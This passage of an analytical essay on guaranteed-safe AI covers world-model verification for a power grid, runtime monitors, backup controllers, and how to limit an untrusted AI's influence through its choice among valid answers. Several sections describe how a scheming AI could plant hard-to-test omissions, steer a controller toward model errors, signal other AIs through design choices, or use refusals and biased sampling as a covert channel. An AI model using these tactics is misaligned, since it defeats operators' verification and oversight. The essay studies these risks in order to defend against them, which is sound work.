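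Of 20 programs that AI wrote from a description that left out the rule, nine passed the test with a perfect score, in each case because no game in the sample depended on the missing rule. A planner that relied on these nine scored 34.5% against an opponent that knew the true rules, whereas evenly matched players would each score about 50%. A hand-written program that lacked only this rule scored 40.4%, so the AI-written ones probably had other small faults.

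If a rule affects a random game with probability *r*, the chance of missing it because it never appears in *N* games is (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>. With *r* = 0.025 and *N* = 40, that is about 36%. Reducing the chance to 1% would take about 180 games, or about 460,000 for a rule that affects one game in 100,000.

More examples didn't repair the programs. The language models didn't work out the missing rule even from games in which it applied. When the description included the rule, all 20 programs passed and played almost evenly. These models could only turn stated rules into code, though newer ones may be better at inferring rules.

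Choosing better tests did help. In a game that Aguilar Martín designed as a test, a faulty model passed all 8,156 checks drawn from 2,000 random games and then lost every game it played. Replacing one random game with one played by a trusted planner exposed the fault. A world model therefore needs testing in the situations its controller will seek out. This was easy in the experiment because the true rules were available for comparison. On a real grid, it could mean pushing equipment toward its limits, where a mistake in the model would do the most harm.

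### Models that are vague but never wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues don't require a world model to predict exactly what will happen. They want it, where feasible, to be a sound overapproximation, which is a model that may be vague but never excludes anything that can really happen. For a situation *s* and an action *a*, let *R*(*s*, *a*) be the set of outcomes that are really possible and *M*(*s*, *a*) the set that the model allows. The model is a sound overapproximation if

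*R*(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *M*(*s*, *a*) for every *s* and *a*.

If a controller is safe for everything in *M*, it must also be safe for everything in *R*.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* illustrates this with a model that specifies only that some temperature will stay below 50 degrees. On the grid, this could be the air temperature around the power lines, which can safely carry less current in hot weather. A model that treats tomorrow's forecast of 34°C as exact will be wrong if the temperature turns out to be 36°C, while one that allows anything below 50°C will be right even on a record-breaking day of 46°C. However, the wider range means the operator has to prove that the controller keeps the lines safe at every temperature below 50°C.

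This costs money, because the controller has to leave spare capacity it will hardly ever need. A bound of 90°C would be even safer, but then the lines could carry so little that perhaps no useful controller would pass. The same approach works for people, whose behavior is much harder to predict than the weather. The model can allow any demand within a wide range without specifying what each household will do.

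An AI-written model can seem more cautious than it is. Suppose an AI system finds that the highest temperature in the grid's records is 43°C, sets the bound at 45°C and adds a comment about the safety margin. An engineer who reads this will probably approve it. But if the AI had earlier deleted a correct reading of 47°C as a sensor fault, the model excludes a temperature that has already occurred.

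The solar panels are a worse case. Suppose the region has 10,000 rooftop installations, and records suggest that each has a 1% chance of switching off in a given hour. To be careful, the AI uses 5%, but it also treats the installations as independent. In the model, about 500 switch off in an average hour, and the chance of losing more than 1,000 is so small that any verifier would ignore it. In reality, a single dip in frequency can switch off all 10,000, so the model rules out the disaster even though it overstates the risk for each installation fivefold. A sound model would allow any number from 0 to 10,000 to switch off at once, and the operator would have to pay for enough reserve power to cover that.

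A language model's background knowledge could cause a similar mistake. Suppose the language model writes a program to model a simple game that contains lava. Because lava is usually something to avoid, it might include a rule that the player can't enter lava, even though the real game allows it. Anyone who used that program to check whether a controller could walk into lava would get a valid proof that it couldn't, even if the controller would do so in the real game.

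People can't prove that a model is sound by collecting observations inside the allowed set, however many they collect, although a single observation outside it proves that the model is unsound. To prove soundness, they need a reason to think that nothing outside the set is possible, such as a physical law or a limit built into the equipment.

### How small errors add up

If a model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a proof covering *n* steps supports a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> that the controller is safe in reality. This is because the model has a probability of at least 1 − *ε* of being right at the first step. If it is, the probability that it is also right at the second is again at least 1 − *ε*, and so on for *n* steps.

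In the earlier example, *ε* was 0.001 and *n* was 1,000, so the guarantee was about 37%. If the grid controller acts every five seconds, 1,000 steps take 83 minutes. To guarantee 99% over the same period, the operator needs an *ε* of about 0.00001, a hundred times smaller.

| Chance of a model error per step | Guarantee for 83 minutes | Guarantee for a day | Guarantee for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
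| 0.001 | 37% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 84% | Almost 0 |
| 0.0000001 | 99.99% | 99.8% | 53% |

These are only lower bounds, because many errors in a model are harmless. The formula also fits some kinds of error better than others. For example, if there is a 5% chance that the whole model rests on a mistaken idea, as in the power-grid audit, the operator faces that risk once, not at every step.

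The limit on *ε* also has to hold at every step, whatever happened in earlier steps. If the operator knows only that each step, considered by itself, has an error probability of at most *ε*, they can safely conclude only the weaker bound 1 − *nε*. For *ε* = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that bound is zero, so the proof gives no guarantee.

It is hard to show by testing that *ε* is small enough. Aguilar Martín uses a bound that also applies here: after *N* independent tests without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 3/*N*. Showing that *ε* is at most 0.00001 therefore takes about 300,000 predictions without an error, or 17 days of running, and supports a 99% guarantee for 83 minutes. Testing time grows in proportion to the period covered, so a 99% guarantee for a year would take about 300 years of testing. Confidence over long periods has to come mostly from understanding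 why the model is right.

Even the 300,000 tests are informative only if they resemble the situations the controller will meet. Suppose the model is wrong in one situation out of 100,000. If the controller met these situations at random, *ε* would be 0.00001. But a controller searches for actions that score well in the model, and an action can score well because the model is wrong. If the model leaves out the wear on a transformer, overloading it seems harmless, and the controller may do it every evening.

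This happens without malice, as it did in the chess game, where skilled play made the missing rule about 20 times as important. Someone who knows where the model is wrong, or a scheming AI that left the error there, can do worse by steering the grid straight to it. The probability of an error at that step is then close to 1, so the guarantee is worth almost nothing, even if errors are rare on average.

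### Safeguards while the system runs

Experts can audit a model before the system starts. This works best when people can read the model. An expert looking at the coffee shop's graph, for example, could have crossed out the mistaken link between the stocks of coffee and milk. But a missing rule is harder to notice than a wrong one, because no line of code contains the mistake. An engineer who knows about the solar panels might find every statement in the grid model reasonable and still not notice that a rule about them is missing. Writing their own list of ways the grid can fail before opening the AI's model, then checking the model for each one, would help auditors find such gaps. In the chess experiment, adding the missing rule to the description solved a problem that extra examples could not.

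A runtime monitor compares the model's predictions with measurements while the controller is running. Suppose the model allows frequencies between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz over the next five seconds, and the meter reads 49.7. Either the model or the meter is wrong, and in both cases the controller should hand over to something more cautious.

If the model gives probabilities instead of firm limits, the operator has to decide how unlikely a reading must be to trigger the switch. An alarm for any reading with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance would go off about 17 times a day on this grid even if the model were perfect. A stricter threshold would cause fewer false alarms but might miss a slow change. Zou adds that the system must also work out what a detected change means for safety.

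Even a well-tuned monitor can do little if the solar panels all switch off within a second, because its first surprising reading would come when the blackout had already started.

A proof is easier when it covers a shorter period, and the world model doesn't have to predict as far ahead. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Each new proof can start from fresh measurements, so errors in the predicted state don't build up from one period to the next. But if the model has the same chance of error at every step, dividing a day into 24 proofs doesn't change the guarantee for the whole day. A short proof can also miss a danger that arises just after the period it covers. For example, a controller could pass every five-minute check while draining the batteries, then have no safe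 action left when demand peaks in the evening.

A backup controller addresses that last problem. Ammann describes an arrangement called the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more conservative one. For the grid, it would work like this:

1. The advanced controller proposes its next action.
2. The verifier looks a couple of steps ahead and checks whether the backup could still bring the grid back to a safe state from there.
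3. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the backup takes over immediately, while it still can.

The advanced controller only has to keep the system in states from which the backup can rescue it, so nobody has to prove that the advanced controller is safe in the long run. The batteries can't run down unnoticed, because the backup would need them for a rescue.

However, calculating which states the backup can recover from also requires a world model. If this is the same model, with its mistake about the solar panels, the verifier will approve states from which the backup cannot recover. In their example of a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues give the backup its own world model, which makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The grid's backup could likewise assume that all the solar panels might fail at any moment. Running the grid this way would be expensive, but only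 while the backup was in charge, which would be rare.

### Whether the difficulty has only moved

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, objects that with plans of this kind "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to do the hard part, which is showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer people to spend that time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

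Andrew Dickson makes a longer case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, to which Ammann's essay replies. Dickson argues that any guarantee will apply to a severely simplified picture of the world, and that even a good model would need detailed data about the world's initial state. Dickson also points out that existing proofs cover little. Engineers verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

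Sound overapproximation is a good answer to the point about data. The grid operator doesn't need to know how many solar panels are working this morning if the proof covers every number from 0 to 10,000. Overapproximation also partly answers the point about simplification, because a simplified model can be accurate if it is imprecise in the right places. But Dickson could reply that somebody has to know which places those are, and the AI that treated the panels as independent didn't detect that it was leaving anything out.

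Ammann also argues that a model can often ignore fine detail, and mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which the developers represented with three extra springs. The robot could beat most human players, which shows that a crude model can be good enough to act on. But Ammann acknowledges that nobody had proved a limit on the model's error. In table tennis, losing an occasional point does little harm, and the developers can learn from each one.

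Moving the problem from understanding an AI to checking a world model can be worthwhile if the world model is easier to check. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Similarly, an engineer has a better chance of checking a model of power lines than of understanding a neural network that controls them. Hatfield-Dodds's threat modelling then becomes part of the audit, because the auditor needs a list of dangers to find missing rules.

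How much this helps depends on the subject. Engineers understand electrical networks well, and the remaining uncertainty is mostly about equipment settings and customers. Ammann recommends the approach for fields that have a solid scientific basis and aren't dominated by chaotic behavior, such as power grids and supply chains, but considers it unpromising for chatbots. Limiting the approach in this way concedes a good deal to its critics but leaves many important uses.

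#### Ruling out viral infection

The sharpest disagreement is over whether anyone could prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make something dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds says such a proof would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since much of the genetic material in the human body is still unexplained. According to Ammann, Dickson claims that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body at the molecular level.

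Ammann replies that this confuses predicting an illness with ruling one out. You might need the simulation to predict how often someone will cough, but to show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to show that it can't get into a human cell. Ammann proposes checking each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and approving the virus as harmless only if no pair could let it in. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution.

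The logic is sound and answers Dickson's point about whole-body simulation, but the conclusion follows only if several other claims are true. The list of surface proteins has to be complete for every kind of cell and every person. Checking proteins in pairs has to be enough. The method for judging each pair must never miss a real interaction, which is much harder than being right most of the time. Each of these claims is that nothing has been left out, so Hatfield-Dodds's point about unexplained biology matters most here. Vagueness about known interactions only makes the check stricter, but an unknown interaction could make it wrong. The argument also covers only infection, while a machine that is safe in general would have to avoid every other kind of harm.

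Ammann presents the idea as an illustration and says it is too hard for current methods. It shows that a useful guarantee may need far less than a perfect simulation, but not that biologists know enough to give such a guarantee.

#### How much of the modelling to automate

Both sides agree that building models by hand is too slow. Dickson doubts that AI will speed it up before the dangerous systems arrive. Ammann expects AI modelling assistants to develop as programming assistants did, and cites WorldCoder as a sign that the ability is coming. WorldCoder is rather weak evidence, because it learned a famous game with fixed rules. The systems of 2025 and 2026 are better evidence because they can handle chance and hidden information, but they too learned games and simulators, which run on programs that people wrote. A real grid and its customers may be too complex for any program of manageable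 size to capture.

Ammann wants human experts to write the world model and be able to audit all of it, while narrow AI systems suggest pieces and look for counterexamples. Ammann doesn't want to automate the writing completely, because the model would then inherit any mistakes or hidden aims of the AI that wrote it.

The chess experiment suggests that this caution is justified. Nine programs passed a perfect-score test despite lacking a rule, because random games seldom triggered it, and this happened without any attempt to deceive. A scheming AI that knew how the operator would test its model could deliberately leave out something the tests were unlikely to catch. If the operator planned to replay 1,000 ordinary days, the AI could omit something that happens on one day in 100,000, and the model would pass about 99% of the time. If engineers found the gap later, it would look like an honest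 mistake. The operator can make this harder by keeping the tests secret from the AI and by having people who didn't work on the model choose the extreme conditions to try.

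## Limiting what an untrusted AI can do by choosing among valid answers

Suppose the grid operator's world model is sound, the specification forbids every dangerous state of the grid, and the proof is valid. The operator asks an AI system for a controller, and 1,024 different designs would pass the check. The AI chooses which one the operator installs.

A safety specification for a grid covers what the controller does to the grid, but not how easily engineers can maintain the design, whose equipment it calls for, or how it affects the people who read it. A scheming AI could pick the valid design that best serves its own aims in one of these respects, or use its choice to signal to another AI system that sees the result. A proof checker wouldn't reject the design in either case, because it meets the specification.

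### Counting the choices

This influence can be measured in bits. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten such questions can single out one design among 1,024, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. In general, a free choice among *k* acceptable answers carries up to log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits. The AI therefore has up to 10 bits of influence each time it supplies a design, and up to 1,000 bits over 100 designs, which is as much information as about 125 characters of plain text.

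This is an upper limit, and many of the 1,024 designs may differ only in ways that affect nobody. But a few bits can still do harm if weak designs are common. If a fraction *p* of the acceptable designs have some weakness, the AI needs only log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits to make sure the operator gets one of them. Picking out a single weak design among 1,024 takes all 10 bits, but 2 bits are enough if a quarter of the designs share the weakness. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) makes the general point that a limit on information is not a limit on harm, because one well-chosen bit can matter a great deal.

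The AI also has to know which choice would help it. According to *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences*, each bit of information an agent collects about a system lets it reduce the system's disorder by at most one extra bit. Keeping the AI ignorant of who will read its designs should therefore limit what it can achieve by choosing among them. However, an AI that designs grid controllers has to know a lot about the grid.

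### Proving that there is only one answer

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring the AI to prove that its answer is unique as well as correct. The proof must show that the answer *x* satisfies the specification and that any answer *y* satisfying it is the same as *x*. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information.

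Some questions naturally have only one valid answer. For example, a correct specification of sorting allows only one output for the list 3, 1, 2. But countless programs would produce that output, and an AI asked for the program could choose among them. Even if the operator treated programs that always behave alike as the same, anyone who read the code would still see the version the AI picked. To prevent this, the operator would have to convert every program to a standard form or let people run it without reading it. A theorem usually has many valid proofs too, so ideally only the proof checker would read the AI's proof.

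A tie-breaking rule can make an answer unique when the question alone doesn't. For example, the operator could ask for the cheapest safe controller and, if several cost the same, the one whose description comes first alphabetically. This works in principle for any finite list of designs, but the AI has to prove that no cheaper design exists, which is usually much harder than finding a good one. Asking for the optimum also makes the operator rely more heavily on the world model, since the cheapest design may look cheap only because of a mistake in the model.

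The tie-breaking rule also has to come from someone other than the AI. Suppose an AI drafts the rule and could have written any of 1,024 reasonable ones, each leading to a different design. The final design is provably unique under the rule, but the AI still had 10 bits of influence over it by choosing the rule, and the proof doesn't cover that choice.

One commenter on Ammann's essay asked what fraction of economically valuable work would suit this restriction. The essay gives no estimate. The restriction probably suits calculations, yes-or-no questions in mathematics, and scheduling problems where everyone agrees on the objective. It is a poor fit for most engineering, since there are many good ways to build almost anything.

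#### Refusals

Over 100 requests, the AI can still produce any pattern of answers and refusals, so one bit per request adds up to as much as 100 bits. That is a tenth of what it had when it could choose among 1,024 designs for each request.

An operator who responds to a refusal by changing the specification slightly and asking again can give the AI more control over the result. If the operator is willing to try 1,024 variants in turn and install the first design the AI returns, the AI can pick any of them by refusing until the one it wants comes up. It then recovers all 10 bits of choice, even though each variant has provably only one valid answer. A refusal alone doesn't prove that the AI is doing this, because an honest AI would also refuse when a problem is too hard for it.

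The operator can limit this by fixing the list of requests in advance and capping the number of refusals. The operator can also give the refused problems to a different AI system. If that system solves them easily, the operator needs to find out why the first one refused.

Another commenter on the essay pointed out that the plan assumes people are safe from any influence of fewer than some number *N* of bits and will stop using the system before it reaches that number. Nobody knows what *N* is. It probably also depends on time, since 1,000 bits in a minute would be more dangerous than 1,000 bits over a year. The commenter also noted that the time or energy the AI spends on each question could carry information. Delivering every answer after a fixed time would prevent the timing from carrying information, but it would make every request as slow as the slowest one allowed.

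### When many answers have to remain

If allowing only one answer is impractical, Ammann suggests limiting the entropy of the AI's choice (the amount of information the choice contains). The most direct way is to tighten the specification until few designs satisfy it.

| What the AI can do | Bits per request | Bits over 100 requests | What the proof must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply any of 1,024 designs, or refuse | About 10 | About 1,000 | The design meets the specification |
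| Supply any of three designs, or refuse | 2 | 200 | Also that no fourth design meets it |
| Supply one design, or refuse | 1 | 100 | Also that no second design meets it |

Each added restriction may exclude a better design, and someone has to write the restrictions and check that at least one design meets them all.

The alternative is to keep all 1,024 designs and let a random number generator that the AI doesn't control pick one. The AI can then influence the choice only to the extent that the draw is unfair. This is easy if people can list all the designs. For most engineering problems the list is far too long, so an AI has to generate the candidates, and it may be more likely to generate some than others. Developers would have to prove a limit on that bias, and a tighter limit is likely to take more computing. They would also lose some quality, because a fair draw produces a typical acceptable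 design rather than the best one.

The kind of limit also matters, because a bias that is small in relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, can still greatly increase the risk of harm. Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 designs is harmful. A fair draw picks it about 0.1% of the time. If a scheming AI replaces the drawn design with the harmful one 1% of the time, the bias is only about 0.024 bits per design, or 2.4 bits over 100 designs. But the chance that the operator receives the harmful design at least once in those 100 rises from about 9% to 67%.

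A limit on average information would therefore miss something important. A stricter rule could require that no design be more than twice as likely as in a fair draw. The harmful design could then come up at most 0.2% of the time, whatever the AI's goals. This rule is more useful, but proving that it holds for every possible design is harder than measuring an average. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an open research problem the general question of whether anyone can put a theoretical bound on the information that AI systems encode in their outputs.

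### Dalrymple's exchange with Collman

Dalrymple discussed the problem with Joe Collman in 2024, in the comments on the forum post that announced *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies* on LessWrong includes comments from both. Collman doubted that any safety specification could be both achievable and sufficient. The hard case was influence on people's minds, and he asked what rule would let an AI radically change someone's ideas without letting it drive them insane.

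Dalrymple proposed avoiding the question for now. Until researchers solve alignment much more fully, very capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving the agreed goals in the world. For example, a person might be glad of a working power grid but wouldn't chat with the AI that designed it.

Dalrymple then conceded that a truly malicious system could still use irrelevant details of its engineering designs to convey harmful messages, while proving that the designs met the specification. The proposed remedy was further training as a GFlowNet, a neural network that learns to produce each possible answer with a probability proportional to a score. Dalrymple expected this to penalize needless complexity, leaving less room for irrelevant detail, and to penalize strongly favoring some answers over others of equal complexity. Dalrymple thought these penalties together would reduce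 the risk to an acceptable level.

Collman replied that this amounted to saying "the malicious superintelligence can only manipulate your mind indirectly", which wasn't the assurance that "guaranteed safe" suggests. An AI can also manipulate people by leaving things out, and a penalty on complexity doesn't obviously prevent that and might even encourage it. If two valid plans for the grid are identical except that one warns that reserves will run low in August, the plan without the warning is simpler.

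Collman granted that the penalty on biased sampling might be meant to cover omissions, but thought the argument was still too loose to be a guarantee. Collman also doubted any claim that reducing one simple quantity must make a system safer. Reducing it far enough might make the system safe, but the system would then probably do nothing useful. Such penalties would also tend to remove helpful ideas that nobody had thought to ask for.

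They also disagreed about how typical the results should be. Dalrymple wanted to penalize an AI for fixing more facts about the world than its goal required, so that it couldn't steer everyone into one particular future. Collman pointed out that people want many things to be true that no specification mentions. This is a strong objection to random selection in general, because although a fair draw removes the AI's influence, the result is good only if most of the designs that meet the specification are good. If the specification omits something that only a few designs get right, a well-meaning AI would choose better than chance, and a random draw would lose that benefit.

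I think Dalrymple's penalties would probably make covert influence harder, but Collman was right that they are not a guarantee against it.

### The experiment Dalrymple wanted

Dalrymple hoped to fund a test of the idea by the end of 2025. It would have followed the "sleeper agents" approach, in which researchers train a model to behave badly under certain conditions and then see whether a safeguard stops it. Collman supported the experiment, but said a good result would mean only "We haven't yet found a way in which this is unsafe".

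ARIA's main documents on the programme contain no sign that anyone ran the experiment. ARIA's April 2025 call for proposals describes a boxed AI that would supply solutions with proofs of their "correctness and uniqueness", but none of the call's four technical objectives includes the experiment. Under ARIA's 2025 call for the second phase, the main machine-learning work would not have begun until 2026, and ARIA cancelled it before then. Neither Dalrymple's November 2025 interview with ARIA nor Ammann's 2026 thesis mentions the experiment, and the thesis doesn't discuss uniqueness proofs. Another group may have run a similar test.

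Its original sponsor, Dalrymple, has also handed the programme over to Ammann (ARIA, 2026). In later forum comments, Dalrymple describes becoming convinced that recent Claude models are good, while still noticing subtle deceptions from language models every day. Even if correct, this is a judgment about the models' intentions, and the gatekeeper was supposed to make such judgments unnecessary.

A convincing test could start with problems small enough for researchers to list every valid answer. They would choose some property that the specification ignores, such as which of two equally safe suppliers a design uses, and train one model to favor it secretly and a matched model to have no preference. Then they would measure several things, with and without the penalties:

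- how often each model's answers have the property, compared with a fair draw
- how well an observer who knows the secret aim can tell the two models apart
- whether the biased model gets its way through refusals or omissions instead
- how much worse the answers become at the job people wanted done.

The test would need enough answers to reveal rare interference. If the AI substitutes the harmful design once in 100 draws, a sample of 100 would contain no examples of it about a third of the time. In 1,000 draws, the harmful design should appear about 11 times, compared with about once if the draw were fair. The researchers would also have to let the biased model train against the penalties, since a scheming AI would have a strong incentive to evade them.

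If the penalties failed on a list of 1,024 designs, researchers would have little reason to trust them on problems with too many valid answers to count. Even if the penalties worked, researchers would need an argument that they would also work on those larger problems, where nobody can calculate what a fair draw would look like.

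## Judging theoretical alignment research done with AI

An AI system that picks one of 1,024 valid grid controllers must still pick one that meets a specification people have approved. Theoretical research starts before there is a specification. Someone has to decide what "aligned", "explanation" or "agent" will mean, and an AI system that helps with this can influence both which answers count as valid and which one people get.

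### What three programmes hope to prove

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is about agents that start out not knowing what kind of world they are in. If *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the utility that an agent following policy *π* can expect in environment *μ*, its regret is

Regret(*π*, *μ*) = max<sub>*π*′</sub> *V*(*π*′, *μ*) − *V*(*π*, *μ*).

Regret is how much an agent loses by having to learn about its environment, *μ*, instead of knowing it from the start. A regret bound is a theorem that this loss stays below some limit in every environment of a given class. Kosoy hopes to prove one where the loss is measured in the user's own utility, which the agent has to learn as it goes.

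Textbook versions of these theorems assume that the true environment belongs to the class of environments the agent considers, which is implausible when the agent is part of a world far bigger than itself. Kosoy and Alexander Appel therefore developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can be a set of environments and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. Kosoy has asked for money to pay a third human researcher, although much of the work is proving theorems, which AI has recently become very good at.

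ARC wants to estimate how often a neural network will do something without running it over and over. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million test runs have only about a 0.1% chance of turning up an example. ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which starts by treating the parts of the network as unrelated and corrects the estimate wherever someone points out a connection. Suppose two parts are each active on 10% of inputs. The first guess is that both are active on 1%, but learning that they respond to the same feature could raise this to 10%. Such an explanation can mislead if nobody has noticed a further connection, so it isn't a proof, and a proof checker could certify only theorems about the method, not the explanation itself.

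In 2025 ARC's Eric Neyman published a conjecture that makes this hope precise for a simple kind of circuit, which scrambles 3*n* bits reversibly. There are 2<sup>2*n*</sup> inputs that end in *n* zeros, and a random scrambling would send about 2<sup>*n*</sup> of them to outputs that also end in *n* zeros. If a circuit sent none of them there, it would be an extremely unlikely coincidence unless something in the circuit's structure explained it. Neyman conjectured that a single fast program could accept a short explanation for every such circuit while accepting no explanation for 99% of random circuits.

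ARC is the most eager of the three programmes to hand its work to AI, even though its director worries that conceptual research by language models may remain slop.

Agent foundations is a looser field. Its best-known result is probably logical induction, a 2016 attempt by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI to define sensible probabilities for mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. They imagined a market in such claims and called a reasoner good if no efficiently computable trading strategy could make unlimited profits from its prices while risking a limited amount. They proved that an algorithm can meet this standard, though it is far too slow to use. In 2026, people in the field were still asking one another on LessWrong how useful current AI is for this kind of research.

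### Which steps a proof checker covers

All three programmes involve much the same steps, though researchers go back and forth between the steps. The example in the table is a theory of agents that let people switch them off.

| Step | Example | Does a proof checker cover it? | What could reveal a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | What does it cost to make an agent obey a shutdown button? | No | Years of results that nobody can use |
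| Framing definitions | What counts as obeying? | Only whether the definition is well formed | A strange case that fits the definition |
| Conjecturing | Obedience costs almost nothing | Only once someone has a proof or a refutation | A counterexample |
| Proving | The argument for the conjecture | Yes | The checker rejects the proof |
| Judging relevance | Does the theorem apply to a trained neural network? | No | Experiments, or an accident |

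A proof checker does give some protection against bad definitions, because a proof will fail if an AI system invents a useless concept partway through it. But a useless concept in the final statement may well make the proof easier to complete.

Suppose an AI agent in a factory makes one unit a day for 100 days, and the manager has a 50% chance of pressing the shutdown button at the end of day 10. An AI research assistant defines an agent as obedient if it stops whenever it receives the shutdown signal. It then proves that some obedient agent makes at least 99% as much as the best possible agent, obedient or not. The theorem is correct, and Lean would accept the proof. It seems to show that making an agent obedient would reduce its output very little.

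The most productive agent ignores the signal and makes 100 units. An agent that leaves the button alone and obeys it makes 100 units half the time and 10 the other half, for an average of 55. The theorem is true because a third agent can spend the first day cutting the wire from the button and then work for 99 days. This agent never disobeys the signal because it never receives it. The theorem would look even better if the job lasted 1,000 days, because cutting the wire would then reduce output by only 0.1%.

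If the definition also forbids cutting the wire, the best obedient agent makes 55 units and the theorem is false. But agents can interfere in other ways. An agent can change the chance that the manager will press the button by flattering the manager or just by working well, so a rule against affecting that chance would also forbid good work. In a 2015 paper on corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it, Nate Soares and colleagues examined several attempts to solve this problem and could not show that any of them met all their requirements.

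An AI research assistant could, without meaning any harm, choose definitions that make its theorems easy to prove, because rewarding it for strong theorems would favor such definitions. Rewarding provable safety rules favors weak rules in the same way.

### A proof that experts understood afterwards

AI does best at the proving step, and it has improved quickly. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought AI could help a researcher get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fourteen months later an AI system proved a conjecture that Aaronson first presented in 2008.

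The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns the limits of quantum computers. Suppose a quantum algorithm makes *T* queries to its input *X*, a string of bits, and then answers yes or no. The probability that it answers yes is a polynomial *p*(*X*) of degree at most 2*T*. The influence of bit *i* is the average squared change in *p* when that bit flips:

Inf<sub>*i*</sub>(*p*) = E[(*p*(*X*) − *p*(*X*<sup>*i*</sup>))<sup>2</sup>],

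where *X*<sup>*i*</sup> is *X* with bit *i* flipped. According to the conjecture, if *p* varies appreciably from one input to another, some bit has a fairly large influence. An ordinary computer could then imitate the quantum algorithm on most inputs. It would read the most influential bit, fix its value in the polynomial, and repeat until the polynomial hardly varied.

Turturean's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) proved that some bit has influence at least (*ε*/*d*)<sup>7</sup>, where *ε* is the polynomial's variance and *d* is its degree. The best earlier bounds for general polynomials shrank exponentially with the degree.

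Turturean, who works at the start-up Physical Superintelligence, scoped the problem and built the system that ran the AI. Instances of an unreleased Anthropic model searched for existing ideas, proposed and tested new ones, and supervised other instances. The instances had a complete proof on the third day, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026). A model also wrote the first draft of the paper.

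Lean has checked both the main theorem and the version in Aaronson and Ambainis's original terms. According to Infobae, a human reader still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the published conjecture. This is a small job, because the conjecture is a few lines long and people had been working with its definitions for years.

Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, then explained the argument for other experts. The four computer scientists, from MIT and Stanford, arranged the proof around four main steps and related each to earlier work. They accepted a weaker bound to keep the ideas clear. Aaronson considers the proof correct but does not fully understand it, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*.

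The exposition includes a real example of a true but useless statement, a worst-case version of the proof's key lemma. The proof relies on fractional certificates, which assign a weight to each bit of an input. Changing *p* by some amount requires flipping bits whose weights add up to at least that amount. The key lemma guarantees an influential bit as long as the certificate for a typical input has a small total weight. The worst-case version instead uses the total weight of the heaviest certificate. It mostly follows from older results, but it can't prove the conjecture.

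This is because the proof turns *p* into a yes-or-no function by checking whether *p*(*X*) is above some threshold, and certificates become extremely large at inputs where *p*(*X*) is very close to that threshold. Suppose yes and no are equally common, and the certificate size is 33 at nearly every input but 10 million at a few yes inputs and a few no inputs. The key lemma then guarantees an influence of about 1 in 1,000, while the worst-case version guarantees only 1 in 100 trillion.

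Anyone who proved the worst-case version by mistake would find out as soon as they tried the next step. But a mistake in the main definition of a theory of alignment may go unnoticed, because people would start relying on their theorem once they had proved it, with no further step to reveal the problem.

Someone also has to judge what a theorem means in practice, even when it is a good one. Under Turturean's bound, imitating a 10-query algorithm with an error of at most 0.1 on 90% of inputs could take up to about 6.6 × 10<sup>34</sup> queries. That size doesn't matter for the conjecture, which was about whether the number of queries grows polynomially or exponentially. But the developers of a real AI system would learn almost nothing from a regret bound with similar exponents.

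### How well AI does the earlier steps

The evidence on how well AI chooses research questions comes mostly from other fields and is less favorable to AI. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025, then compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The proposals covered the same tasks and methods as the published work but rarely matched its specific approaches.

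A benchmark like this could penalize a model for having a better idea than anyone in the field. But *IdeaTaste* also had experts review proposals without knowing who wrote them, and the ones that matched no human paper did worst, which suggests they were weak ideas.

AI isn't yet a good judge of novelty either. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared automated ratings of research ideas with 25,139 expert ratings. Language models were especially bad at judging novelty because they gave nearly every idea the same mediocre score.

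Framing a definition requires noticing when a problem makes no sense as stated. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* describes a test with 99 problems that were deliberately missing an assumption or self-contradictory. No model identified the flaw in even half of them. More computing made the models better at solving sound problems but not at spotting flawed ones. Newer models have replaced all the ones tested, so the scores are a poor guide to current ability. The more lasting concern is that training a model to solve problems may not teach it to notice when they are flawed.

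Conjectures are easier to check, since a counterexample can disprove them, and human experts get them wrong too. In 2023 Lovett and Zhang proposed a plan for proving the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The plan depended on a second conjecture, to which Blanc and colleagues describe a counterexample.

### Judgment with and without a score

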